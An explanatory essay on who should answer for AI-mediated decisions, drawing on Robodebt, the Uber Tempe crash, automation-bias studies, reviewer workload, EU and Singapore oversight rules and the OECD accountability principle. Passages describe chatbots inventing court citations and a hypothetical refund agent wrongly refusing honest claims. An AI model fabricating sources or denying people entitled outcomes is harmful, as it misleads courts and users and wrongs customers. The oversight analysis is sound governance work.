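Thompson also rejected the view that responsibility belongs to whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, partly because leaders often cannot know or prevent what their subordinates do. He noticed that when leaders publicly "take responsibility", it can become a ritual with no consequences for them. He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

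A sponsor may lack important information through no fault of her own or anyone else's. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions, doubts and dissent as an analysis moves up an organisation. Suppose the retailer's engineers report that the refund agent judges 95% of photographs correctly, but that they tested it only on well-lit ones. An AI system summarises the report, a manager turns the summary into a slide, and the chief operating officer reads "95% accurate". The figure is correct and nobody has lied to her, but she doesn't learn that the test used only well-lit photographs.

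Hill distinguishes this problem from AI's opacity. A sponsor might have good grounds to approve a system that nobody can fully explain, provided that its limits and test results reach her in a usable form. She might also approve a fully explainable system without good grounds because the warnings never reached her. Asking for more detail does not always help, since a long report may bury a crucial warning that a short summary might have kept. Hill's paper is conceptual, and he has not measured how often warnings are lost.

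Even a well-informed sponsor has limited attention. If the chief operating officer spent one minute on each of the refund agent's 4,000 daily requests, she would need about 67 hours a day. Defenders of a single sponsor would fairly reply that she answers for the arrangements and not for each refund, and the British idea of reasonable steps relies on this point. But her accountability is then only as good as the samples, alerts and other people's reports she has to depend on.

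The sponsor may not have made the choices that do the most damage. She approved the project before an engineer wrote the instruction that leads the agent to reject short messages, and before the head of returns set the £150 limit that keeps those claims away from reviewers. If she alone has to answer for the harm, the engineer and the head of returns have less reason to be careful, and the retailer may learn little about what went wrong. Addleshaw Goddard similarly asks what role falls to software engineers outside the regulated firm, and to a manager who approved a tool but did not run it.

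A sponsor's incentives can conflict with her duty to ask questions. An executive who championed an AI project may earn her bonus, or her next job, from the savings it promised. A pause puts these rewards at risk immediately, whereas harm to customers may be discovered much later and may not be traced to her. Making the same person responsible for adoption and safety gives her a reason to prefer reassuring reports.

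Finally, executives change jobs, and a board may have no more power over a former sponsor than over a former engineer who left a faulty setting behind. The TSB case shows that a regulator can pursue someone after he has left, at least in a sector with strong rules, but most organisations that use AI have no such regulator.

A senior sponsor is still useful. Some respondents to the British consultation warned that cutting the number of senior management functions too far could leave gaps and give the remaining managers too much responsibility. They wanted each important risk to belong clearly to one named person.

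### Two mismatches

The most systematic argument for spreading accountability comes from a theory by Grote and colleagues, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026. They want accountability to match control because control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it. The match can fail in two ways.

A person who is accountable for an AI system but has little or no control over it wants to prevent harm but can't. Someone with control but no accountability could prevent harm, but may have no reason to look beyond her own interests. Both problems can arise together when the person in control passes accountability to someone who has no control. For example, an engineering manager might leave a known defect in the refund agent and add a line to the reviewers' instructions saying they are responsible for catching its errors.

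In this theory, who should be accountable depends on how far a system adapts by itself and how well people can understand it. When users can understand and correct a simple system, they can answer for its results, and its developers answer for giving them the means to do so. If users can no longer understand the system, the developers should become accountable for its use, and they may still be able to "freeze" it once it is accurate enough. When even the developers cannot predict it, they can limit where it operates. For example, they might let a face-recognition system trained on well-lit photographs judge only well-lit photographs.

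Grote and colleagues hold senior management accountable in the extreme case, where senior managers push developers to the limit of what they can control without adequate testing or monitoring. Their theory therefore puts the most responsibility on executives when executives' decisions have caused the people below them to lose control.

Senior managers don't have to set all the rules themselves. In centralised governance, the senior managers of one leading firm set the rules and deal with every other party separately. Grote and colleagues prefer decentralised governance, in which developers, users and their managers agree on the rules together and share control and accountability. They think this suits AI because the relevant knowledge is scattered, and because using a system can change it in ways that nobody foresaw at the design stage.

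Joint decisions could easily become a contest for the most control and the least accountability. The theory therefore relies on integrative bargaining, a form of negotiation in which the parties look for joint gains. For example, a developer who makes a system easier to understand gives up some secrecy but may face fewer legal claims because users make fewer errors. Grote and colleagues expect these bargains to be more likely when the parties share information, try to see the problem from each other's side and accept a common norm of accountability.

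The paper presents these ideas as six propositions for future research to test. The evidence for them is indirect. Grote and colleagues cite a study in which more freedom at work reduced the stress of being accountable. They also cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability reduces biases in decisions only if people understand those biases. Both sources support the claim that accountability works better when people have some control, but neither tests whether decentralised governance gives them that control.

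The case studies are suggestive at best. Researchers and a public health agency building a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool consulted widely and chose a model that everyone involved could understand, although far more complex models were slightly more accurate. In another organisation, a human resources team mediated between data scientists building a hiring tool and the managers whose performance ratings they needed. In both cases, people negotiated over control, but neither case has a comparison group that left the decisions to one executive.

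The harder problem is that powerful parties often get their way. Grote and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention Uber's refusal to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers' work. They hope such parties will give up some control once they see that cooperation serves them better, but a company that profits from the present arrangement may not see it that way. Their theory also depends on people sharing responsibility rather than diffusing it, and offers no test for which is happening while a system is running.

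### Should the organisation answer instead?

A third position holds the organisation itself accountable, and individuals only for serious personal wrongdoing. This has practical advantages because a company has the money to compensate people, still exists after its managers have left, and can change the budgets and targets that shaped their behaviour. Customers can also have a complaint heard without first finding out which engineer wrote which instruction.

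There is also a philosophical argument that a group can be responsible in its own right, in addition to any responsibility its members bear. Christian List and Philip Pettit make this argument in *Group Agency* (2011). An organisation can hold a position that none of its members holds. Suppose a company approves an AI system only if it is safe, lawful and useful, and three directors vote on each condition separately. Each director thinks a different condition fails, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the company approves the system, even though all three directors would have rejected it. If only individuals can be responsible, it is hard to say who got this wrong, because each director voted honestly.

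Those who want named individuals held accountable reply that organisations act only through people. Someone designed the three-vote procedure, and someone could have asked whether the directors wanted the system at all. A fine on an organisation also falls on shareholders or taxpayers, few of whom had any influence over the system. If managers expect the company to pay while they keep their bonuses, the penalty may not change what they do. These are strong objections to holding only the organisation accountable, but they are weaker against List and Pettit, who do not excuse the individuals.

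### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of all three positions because a Royal Commission later established in detail who knew what. The scheme was rule-based automation, not AI. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income.

The scheme's central fault was the way it averaged income. Welfare entitlements depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for a longer period, which the scheme divided evenly. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and properly claim benefits. The scheme would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and count A$500 in each, including those in which she had earned nothing. It could then treat her as having hidden income and bill her for a debt she didn't owe.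 She would have to prove that she didn't owe it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Its findings about four groups bear on who could have stopped the scheme.

| Who | What they knew | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The social services minister in 2015, Scott Morrison | A briefing had indicated that the plan would need new legislation | Ask why a later Cabinet paper said that it would not | He took the plan to Cabinet without asking |
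| The head of the human services department | That the Cabinet paper was misleading, in the Commission's view | Correct the paper, or later seek legal advice and halt the scheme | She stayed silent |
| Government lawyers | In-house lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law; an outside firm's draft advice in 2018 also found against it | Advise, but not stop the scheme | Officials left the 2018 advice in draft |
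| Frontline compliance staff | That averaging was producing false debts | Object, and correct some individual cases | One wrote to the head of the department in early 2017, and the scheme continued |

Morrison rejected the Commission's findings against him and said that he had relied on his department's advice.

At first sight, the scheme supports the case for a senior sponsor. The compliance officer and the lawyers had the relevant knowledge but no power to halt anything. A minister or department head could have halted the scheme by asking a single well-chosen question, and might have asked it if they had expected to answer personally to a regulator, as senior managers at British banks do.

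But Robodebt had powerful sponsors. The plan was expected to save about A$1.2 billion, and the Commission linked the department head's silence to her knowledge that the minister wanted the plan and that the savings depended on averaging. Naming either of them as accountable for the scheme would not have removed that reason for silence. The warning about legislation also disappeared between the early briefing and the Cabinet paper. Hill describes similar losses, but is concerned with innocent ones, and the Commission did not think this one was entirely innocent.

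Ministerial turnover made things worse. Morrison left the social services portfolio in September 2015, a year before the scheme's main rollout, and the human services portfolio changed hands four times between 2015 and 2019. Each new minister took over a system that predecessors had already approved.

The view that many people should be accountable also gets mixed support. Both of Grote and colleagues' mismatches were present. The staff who faced angry citizens were accountable but had no control, and for years the people at the top had control but faced few consequences. Making more people accountable would not have helped unless some of those who knew about the fault could stop the debts. Responsibility was already divided, with one department handling policy and law and another running the scheme, so each could treat the scheme's legality as the other's concern.

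The government was eventually held accountable as an organisation. In 2021 a federal judge approved a class-action settlement, finding that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. People got redress without having to prove which official had wronged them, and no individual could have paid such sums. But the money came from taxpayers, and most of it came years after the harm.

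Accountability for individuals came later still, in 2024, when an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not fine or demote those who had already left. Robodebt is one extreme case, so it cannot show which arrangement usually works best. It does show that a scheme with senior backers, knowledgeable staff and a solvent organisation behind it can still run for four years, because the staff who knew about its problems could not stop it and nobody with the power to do so asked about them.

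### Do more names add care or dilute it?

The disagreement is about whether people take less care when they share accountability. Supporters of a single sponsor fear that two accountable people would each rely on the other, while opponents expect the second person to catch what the first missed.

A classic experiment supports the fear that people are less likely to act when they think others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students in separate rooms talk over an intercom, then played the sound of one of the speakers having a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. However, a meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) found that the presence of others made less difference in dangerous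 emergencies.

Darley and Latané's students had no assigned job, whereas a senior sponsor or reviewer has one. Thomas Moriarty (1975) tested the effect of assigning a job by staging thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had asked a nearby stranger to watch his things, 19 of 20 strangers intervened, compared with 4 of 20 when he had only made some other small request. This is good evidence that giving a particular person a particular duty changes behaviour, though guarding a radio for a few minutes is far easier than answering for an AI system.

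Experiments on checking work are more relevant here. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. Late in the task, the robot missed some defects. People working with the robot found 3.3 of these defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups had searched almost all of each image, so those working with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

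Hospitals have tried having a second person check medicines. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children. Hospital rules required two nurses to check many of these doses, but the second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer before checking. The compulsory checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors, though errors were less likely when two nurses checked a dose without being required to. The study was observational, and nurses may have chosen to double-check in circumstances that differed in other ways.

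Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) for financial firms has a second layer of accountability below senior managers. Firms must certify each year that staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Most respondents to the government's consultation wanted to remove this requirement from legislation, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought it supported a culture of individual accountability below the top. The government sided with the majority, but it will let the regulators design something more flexible.

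*Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026) applies to AI, by analogy, a survey of 2,891 European leaders about how organisations govern inclusive culture. Smith found that accountability was already spread across levels and functions. She argues that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance reviews and managers' authority, because shared responsibility can otherwise become diffuse. Leaders' reports about culture are weak evidence about AI systems, but her conclusion is consistent with the experiments.

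Naming more accountable people seems most likely to make each of them less careful when they all have the same duty and know it. At the retailer, a second executive who co-signs the launch of the refund agent may add very little. But an engineer accountable for the agent's instructions and a head of returns accountable for wrongly refused claims each have a duty that nobody else has. The best remaining argument for a sponsor is that someone has to notice problems that neither duty covers. No experiment has yet compared these arrangements in organisations that run AI systems.

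## What can fairly be asked of reviewers and individual users?

Each of the retailer's five reviewers makes refund decisions that nobody else will check. If one approves a fraudulent claim or turns down an honest one, the head of returns can ask her why, but whether it is fair to blame her depends largely on what the retailer gave her to work with.

### Five conditions

Ignorance and compulsion, the excuses that Thompson accepted for officials, can also excuse someone at a screen. A reviewer can't easily plead ignorance if she has the information, competence and time to judge a case. She can't easily plead compulsion if she has the authority to refuse and some protection when she does. At the retailer, that would mean:

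- **Information:** she sees the customer's message, the photographs and the order, and knows what kinds of mistake the agent makes.
- **Competence:** she knows the returns policy and can tell a broken kettle from a worn one.
- **Time:** she has enough minutes per case to look at the evidence, and not only at the agent's summary of it.
- **Authority to refuse:** she can overrule the agent without asking anyone.
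- **Protection:** her pay, targets and job do not suffer when she overrules the agent or slows the queue.

People who lack one of these still have some responsibility. A reviewer who never sees the photographs is not to blame for missing a faked one, but her manager can fairly expect her to report that she isn't getting them. The Robodebt compliance officer who wrote to the head of the department did about as much as anyone could ask of someone who had no power to stop the debts.

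IMDA warns that when agents take over entry-level tasks, staff may lose the basic skills those tasks used to teach. A reviewer who joins the retailer in five years may never have handled a refund from start to finish.

### The moral crumple zone

In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water, and the reading that operators relied on was misleading. They shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

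The accident is one of the main examples Elish (2019) uses to explain her term in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had only limited power to prevent, and people still think the technology is sound.

The rules around a system can put the blame on its human operator without anyone intending it, so Elish's point is broader than scapegoating. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when the autopilot does most of the flying. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a bad handover between them causes a crash, only the pilot can officially have failed.

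Some accidents don't have this effect. The overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones when an accident gets immediate publicity. She also contrasts the operators at Three Mile Island, who knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, with Therac-25 technicians, who could not tell that anything had failed. Her article draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

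### The test car in Tempe

Elish opens with a death whose legal consequences took another four years to settle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

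The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg, the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so Vasquez, the vehicle's operator, had to respond. She had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

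The backup driver's personal phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed this, saying she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the other one. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

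| Who | What they could have changed | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and put her phone away | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years of supervised probation |
| Her supervisors | Reviewed footage from the camera that faced her | No criminal charges |
| Uber's test division | Kept a second operator in the car; kept the Volvo's own emergency braking on; let its system brake to soften a crash; hired a safety manager | No criminal charges; a settlement with Herzberg's family; the end of its testing in Arizona |

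The supervisors had good reason to look at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, sacked nine and retrained the others. But they usually checked only after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

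Uber had the most effective remedies. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each car so that it could run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers solved both technical problems, and Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

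The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. Assigning blame is a matter for prosecutors, not the NTSB. In March 2019 a county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the attorney gave no reasons. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reported that the same letter advised the police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023.

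Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The two to four seconds that the NTSB calculated weaken this defence. Vasquez also had three weeks of training, a clear rule against using a phone and full authority to brake. She was not purely a moral crumple zone, and the prosecutor had a point in telling the court that she "had one job and one job only".

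However, the NTSB reviewed decades of research and found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber gave Vasquez this task, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked how she was doing. It was fair to hold her accountable for using her phone, but it is much harder to see why she was the only one criminally charged.

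### How well people catch AI errors

A refund reviewer has an easier task than a safety driver because she can take time over each case. Even so, people who check AI output case by case miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors (29% of those that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

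Wrong advice can also make experts worse than they would be alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they get it.

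Other studies found less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave an identification task to people from the US Military Academy at West Point and to members of the public. One group switched to wrong AI suggestions at a rate of 3.9% and the other at 9.0%, and both were more likely to reject correct advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and often knew little about it. Evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The radiologists are an exception, so expertise helps but does not always prevent the bias.

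Checking a draft against the evidence seems to help reviewers most. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could check a draft about a company's accounts by looking up individual lines in them. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These figures do not transfer to people, but a human who only rereads a plausible draft has the same problem as the AI reviewer without lookups. Explanations from the AI system being reviewed help less dependably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

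Human review can still be well worth having. In medical notes produced by speech recognition, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. In a small test described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted the error, and the least experienced left it in.

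### Ten hours of work in an eight-hour shift

The reviewer has little influence over how much checking she can do. The retailer's agent passes 5% of its 4,000 daily requests to reviewers, or 200 cases a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, five reviewers can easily manage, with 40 cases and two hours of checking each. If the retailer moves four of them to other work, the fifth has ten hours of checking to fit into an eight-hour shift.

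She can cut each check to 2.4 minutes, or keep to three minutes and leave 40 cases unchecked. A lunch break makes either option worse. The time available for each case is:

minutes per case = (reviewers × 480) ÷ (daily requests × share passed on)

| Reviewers | Share passed on | Cases a day | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 200 | 12 |
| 2 | 5% | 200 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 5% | 200 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 400 | 1.2 |
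| 1 | 4% | 160 | 3 |

The reviewer sets none of these numbers. The chief operating officer decides how many reviewers there are, and the head of returns sets the £150 limit, which largely determines the share of cases passed on. Between them they control the quality of the review, although neither reviews cases. If they allow 2.4 minutes per case, they should answer for the errors a careful person would miss in that time, and the reviewer should answer for those she would have caught if she had used the time well.

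Raising the limit until only 160 cases come through would restore the three minutes, but 40 more customers a day would then get a decision that no human checks. If cases are still waiting when the shift ends, automatically paying them favours fraudsters and refusing them punishes honest customers. Somebody has to decide how to handle those cases, and the reviewer should not have to make that choice by running out of time.

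Three minutes may not be enough. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. The retailer could time some careful checks before it sets staffing levels.

The retailer could also choose cases for review by how likely the agent is to be wrong, not only by their value. *Counting the Bandages* treats checking as worthwhile when the error rate multiplied by the cost of a missed error exceeds the cost of the check. If a wrong decision creates an hour of complaints work for the retailer and a three-minute check would catch it, checking is worthwhile for any group of claims with an error rate above 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Claims with very short messages might be one such group, even when the refund is only £20. This calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the customer, so the 5% threshold is probably too high.

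### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm, reassure the public that a human makes the final decision, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

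The same thing could happen at the retailer. A director asks whether the refund agent is safe, and the head of returns replies that people review the suspicious cases. The board approves the agent on that basis, although nobody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of human oversight works. The public would get to review that justification before an agency could go ahead.

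Researchers who design oversight accept much of this criticism. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. It recommends designing oversight deliberately, with trained people in assigned roles, and judging it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. It also recommends several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. At the retailer, a reviewer who sees one refused claim with a three-word message has little reason to be suspicious, but an analyst who sees 300 in a week does.

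The two sides differ mainly over what to do while nobody knows whether the oversight works. Green would not let the agency go ahead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* leaves open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. One of its contributors, Johann Laux, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in 2026 that he would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone relies on it, but he accepted that businesses may not wait. For a refund agent, Green's demand seems reasonable because the test is easy to run. The retailer could slip 50 claims with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers get right. A test is harder to arrange when errors are rare or take years to show up, and Green's stricter position would then keep some useful systems from being deployed.

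### What the EU and Singapore ask of employers

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not retail refunds. If a bank assigns an untrained clerk to oversee its credit-scoring system, the bank has failed in its duty whether or not the clerk makes a mistake.

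The article covers competence and authority directly. It does not mention time or protection from retaliation, though "support" could reasonably include both. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reads the Act as requiring continuous oversight by people who question and override wrong outputs, at least until a court rules otherwise. Reviewers would find it hard to provide that oversight in 2.4 minutes per case.

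The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it. Laux explained that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were not ready. He also worried that a company could hand its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to say it had instructed her. The company would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked.

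In its voluntary framework, Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also advises them to track response times, since very quick decisions may indicate automation bias or fatigue, and to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

These figures take little effort to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose the agent is wrong in eight of the 200 cases it passes on. A perfect reviewer would override it eight times, a rate of 4%. A reviewer who overrode eight cases at random would have the same rate but would usually catch none of the errors. A reviewer who performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, catching 44% of errors and objecting to 10% of correct decisions, would override about 23 cases, or 11%. She would look the most vigilant of the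 three but would miss more than half the errors and wrongly reverse about 19 correct decisions.

Response times have a similar weakness. A reviewer who knows her employer is timing her can leave a case open without studying it, and an expert may be fast because she is good. Both measures are much more useful alongside planted cases with known answers, which show whether the overrides were right. If every reviewer does badly on the planted cases, the most likely explanation is the staffing, the training or the screen design. Disciplining the slowest or least accurate reviewer would then create a moral crumple zone, because she would take the blame for a problem she didn't control.

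### Lawyers who file invented cases

Some individual users have far more control than a refund reviewer. A lawyer, for example, can choose not to use a chatbot, and she has the training to judge its answers. A chatbot can produce a convincing reference to a court case that never existed, but she can look the case up in a legal database in a minute or two. She vouches for the filing by signing it, and judges have had little sympathy for lawyers who don't check their citations.

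Courts have also fined colleagues of the person who used the AI tool. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had generated them $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing and they had not read it. In *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock*, in February 2026, a federal judge in Kansas imposed fines totalling $12,000. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT received the largest, $5,000, and colleagues who had failed to check his work received smaller ones.

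In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow had added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues, including the leader of their practice group, and disqualified all three from the case. She did not sanction the firm, which she thought had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided in California two months earlier, a court-appointed special master ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise the individual lawyers. One firm had passed on AI-generated research, and the other had used it without checking it.

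Inexperience can count in a lawyer's favour. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a trainee barrister who had cited five non-existent cases in *Ayinde v Haringey*. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court did not accept her explanation. It referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and because of questions about how her chambers had trained and supervised her. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to stop such filings.

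These rulings fit the five conditions fairly well. The lawyers had everything they needed to check a citation, and the supervisors who signed could have asked whether anyone had checked. An employee would have a better excuse if her firm made her use the chatbot and expected twenty filings a day. She would then be closer to the position of the reviewer with 200 refunds.

People can also put themselves in a position where they cannot check an agent's work. IMDA gives the example of users who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust. Such a user might build a booking system for her employer that leaks customers' details. Even if she could not have spotted the flaw, she is responsible, like the drunk driver, because of an earlier choice, in her case to rely on code she could not judge. Her employer shares the responsibility if her manager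 knew she was no engineer and put the system into use anyway.

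## What does the OECD accountability principle require, and of whom?

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the retailer's directors, engineers and reviewers a short international statement of their duties. It has five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The last principle, 1.5, covers accountability in three clauses, and what it requires depends heavily on a few words in them.

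### A commitment by governments

The OECD's Council, its governing body, adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. It was the first standard on AI agreed between governments, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles based on it. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024. By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the Recommendation, including eight that were not OECD members, among them Brazil and Singapore (OECD, 2024).

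A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD calls it a political commitment and expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out. Companies and employees have made no such commitment. The Council only "calls on" them to follow the principles "according to their respective roles". A customer could not sue the retailer for breaching Principle 1.5, although national law might give her a claim on similar grounds.

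The original accountability principle was a single sentence (OECD, 2019). Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, covered risk management and traceability, which means keeping records that let someone reconstruct what happened and why. In 2024 the Council moved both into Principle 1.5, on accountability. The OECD explained that they apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. The Council also added a duty to conduct business responsibly, and named labour rights and intellectual property among the risks to manage.

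Under the 2019 text, a log of the refund agent's decisions was a safety measure, like the £150 cap in the payment software. After the move, the log is also part of how the retailer answers for what the agent did.

### The three clauses at the retailer

Clause (a) makes "AI actors", roughly the people and organisations with an active part in a system's life, accountable for the system's proper functioning and for respecting the other four principles. They should also ensure traceability under clause (b), and manage risks in each phase of the system's life and co-operate with one another, suppliers and users under clause (c).

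The OECD does not divide these duties by job. At the retailer, one reasonable division would be:

| Duty | Director | Engineer | Employee (reviewer or clerk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper functioning | Decide how many honest claims the agent may wrongly refuse, and ask for the figure | Test the agent against that limit and repair faults | Judge each case with care; report wrong decisions |
| The other principles | Pay for a complaints process that can reverse a refusal | Build an off switch, and make the agent give its main reason for each refusal | Tell customers that an AI agent made the decision and how to contest it |
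| Traceability | Have the minutes record why the board approved the agent and on what evidence | Log each decision, each change to the instructions and who made it | Write down the reason for each override |
| Risk management | Review the risks before launch, after major changes and before retirement | Test every update and watch for changes in behaviour | Report patterns, such as refusals of very short messages |
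| Co-operation | Require the model's supplier to give notice of changes | Exchange fault reports with the supplier | Pass on what customers say |

The OECD does not define "proper functioning". If the directors wanted the agent to wear down customers who had valid claims, and it did so reliably, they could say that it was functioning properly. The second half of clause (a) rules out that defence because it also requires respect for the other principles, which include fairness and a way for people to challenge decisions that harm them.

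The second half also covers human control. Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should provide "capacity for human agency and oversight". Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Council added this provision in 2024, after the OECD had pointed to growing concern that people might lose control of AI systems. The provision states only that these mechanisms should "be in place", without specifying who should provide them, but clause (a) makes AI actors accountable for respecting that principle too. If the retailer launched its agent with no way to stop it, the board and the engineers would both have failed under clause (a), even if every refund had been correct so far.

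### Four qualifiers

The duties in Principle 1.5 vary with an actor's role and ability to act, the context, and the state of the art. The OECD does not apply all four factors to every clause.

Accountability depends on role and context. An engineer is more accountable than a director for the agent's code. Context affects how much care is needed. Checking a few decisions each day may be enough for £20 refunds but far too little for welfare payments that people need for food.

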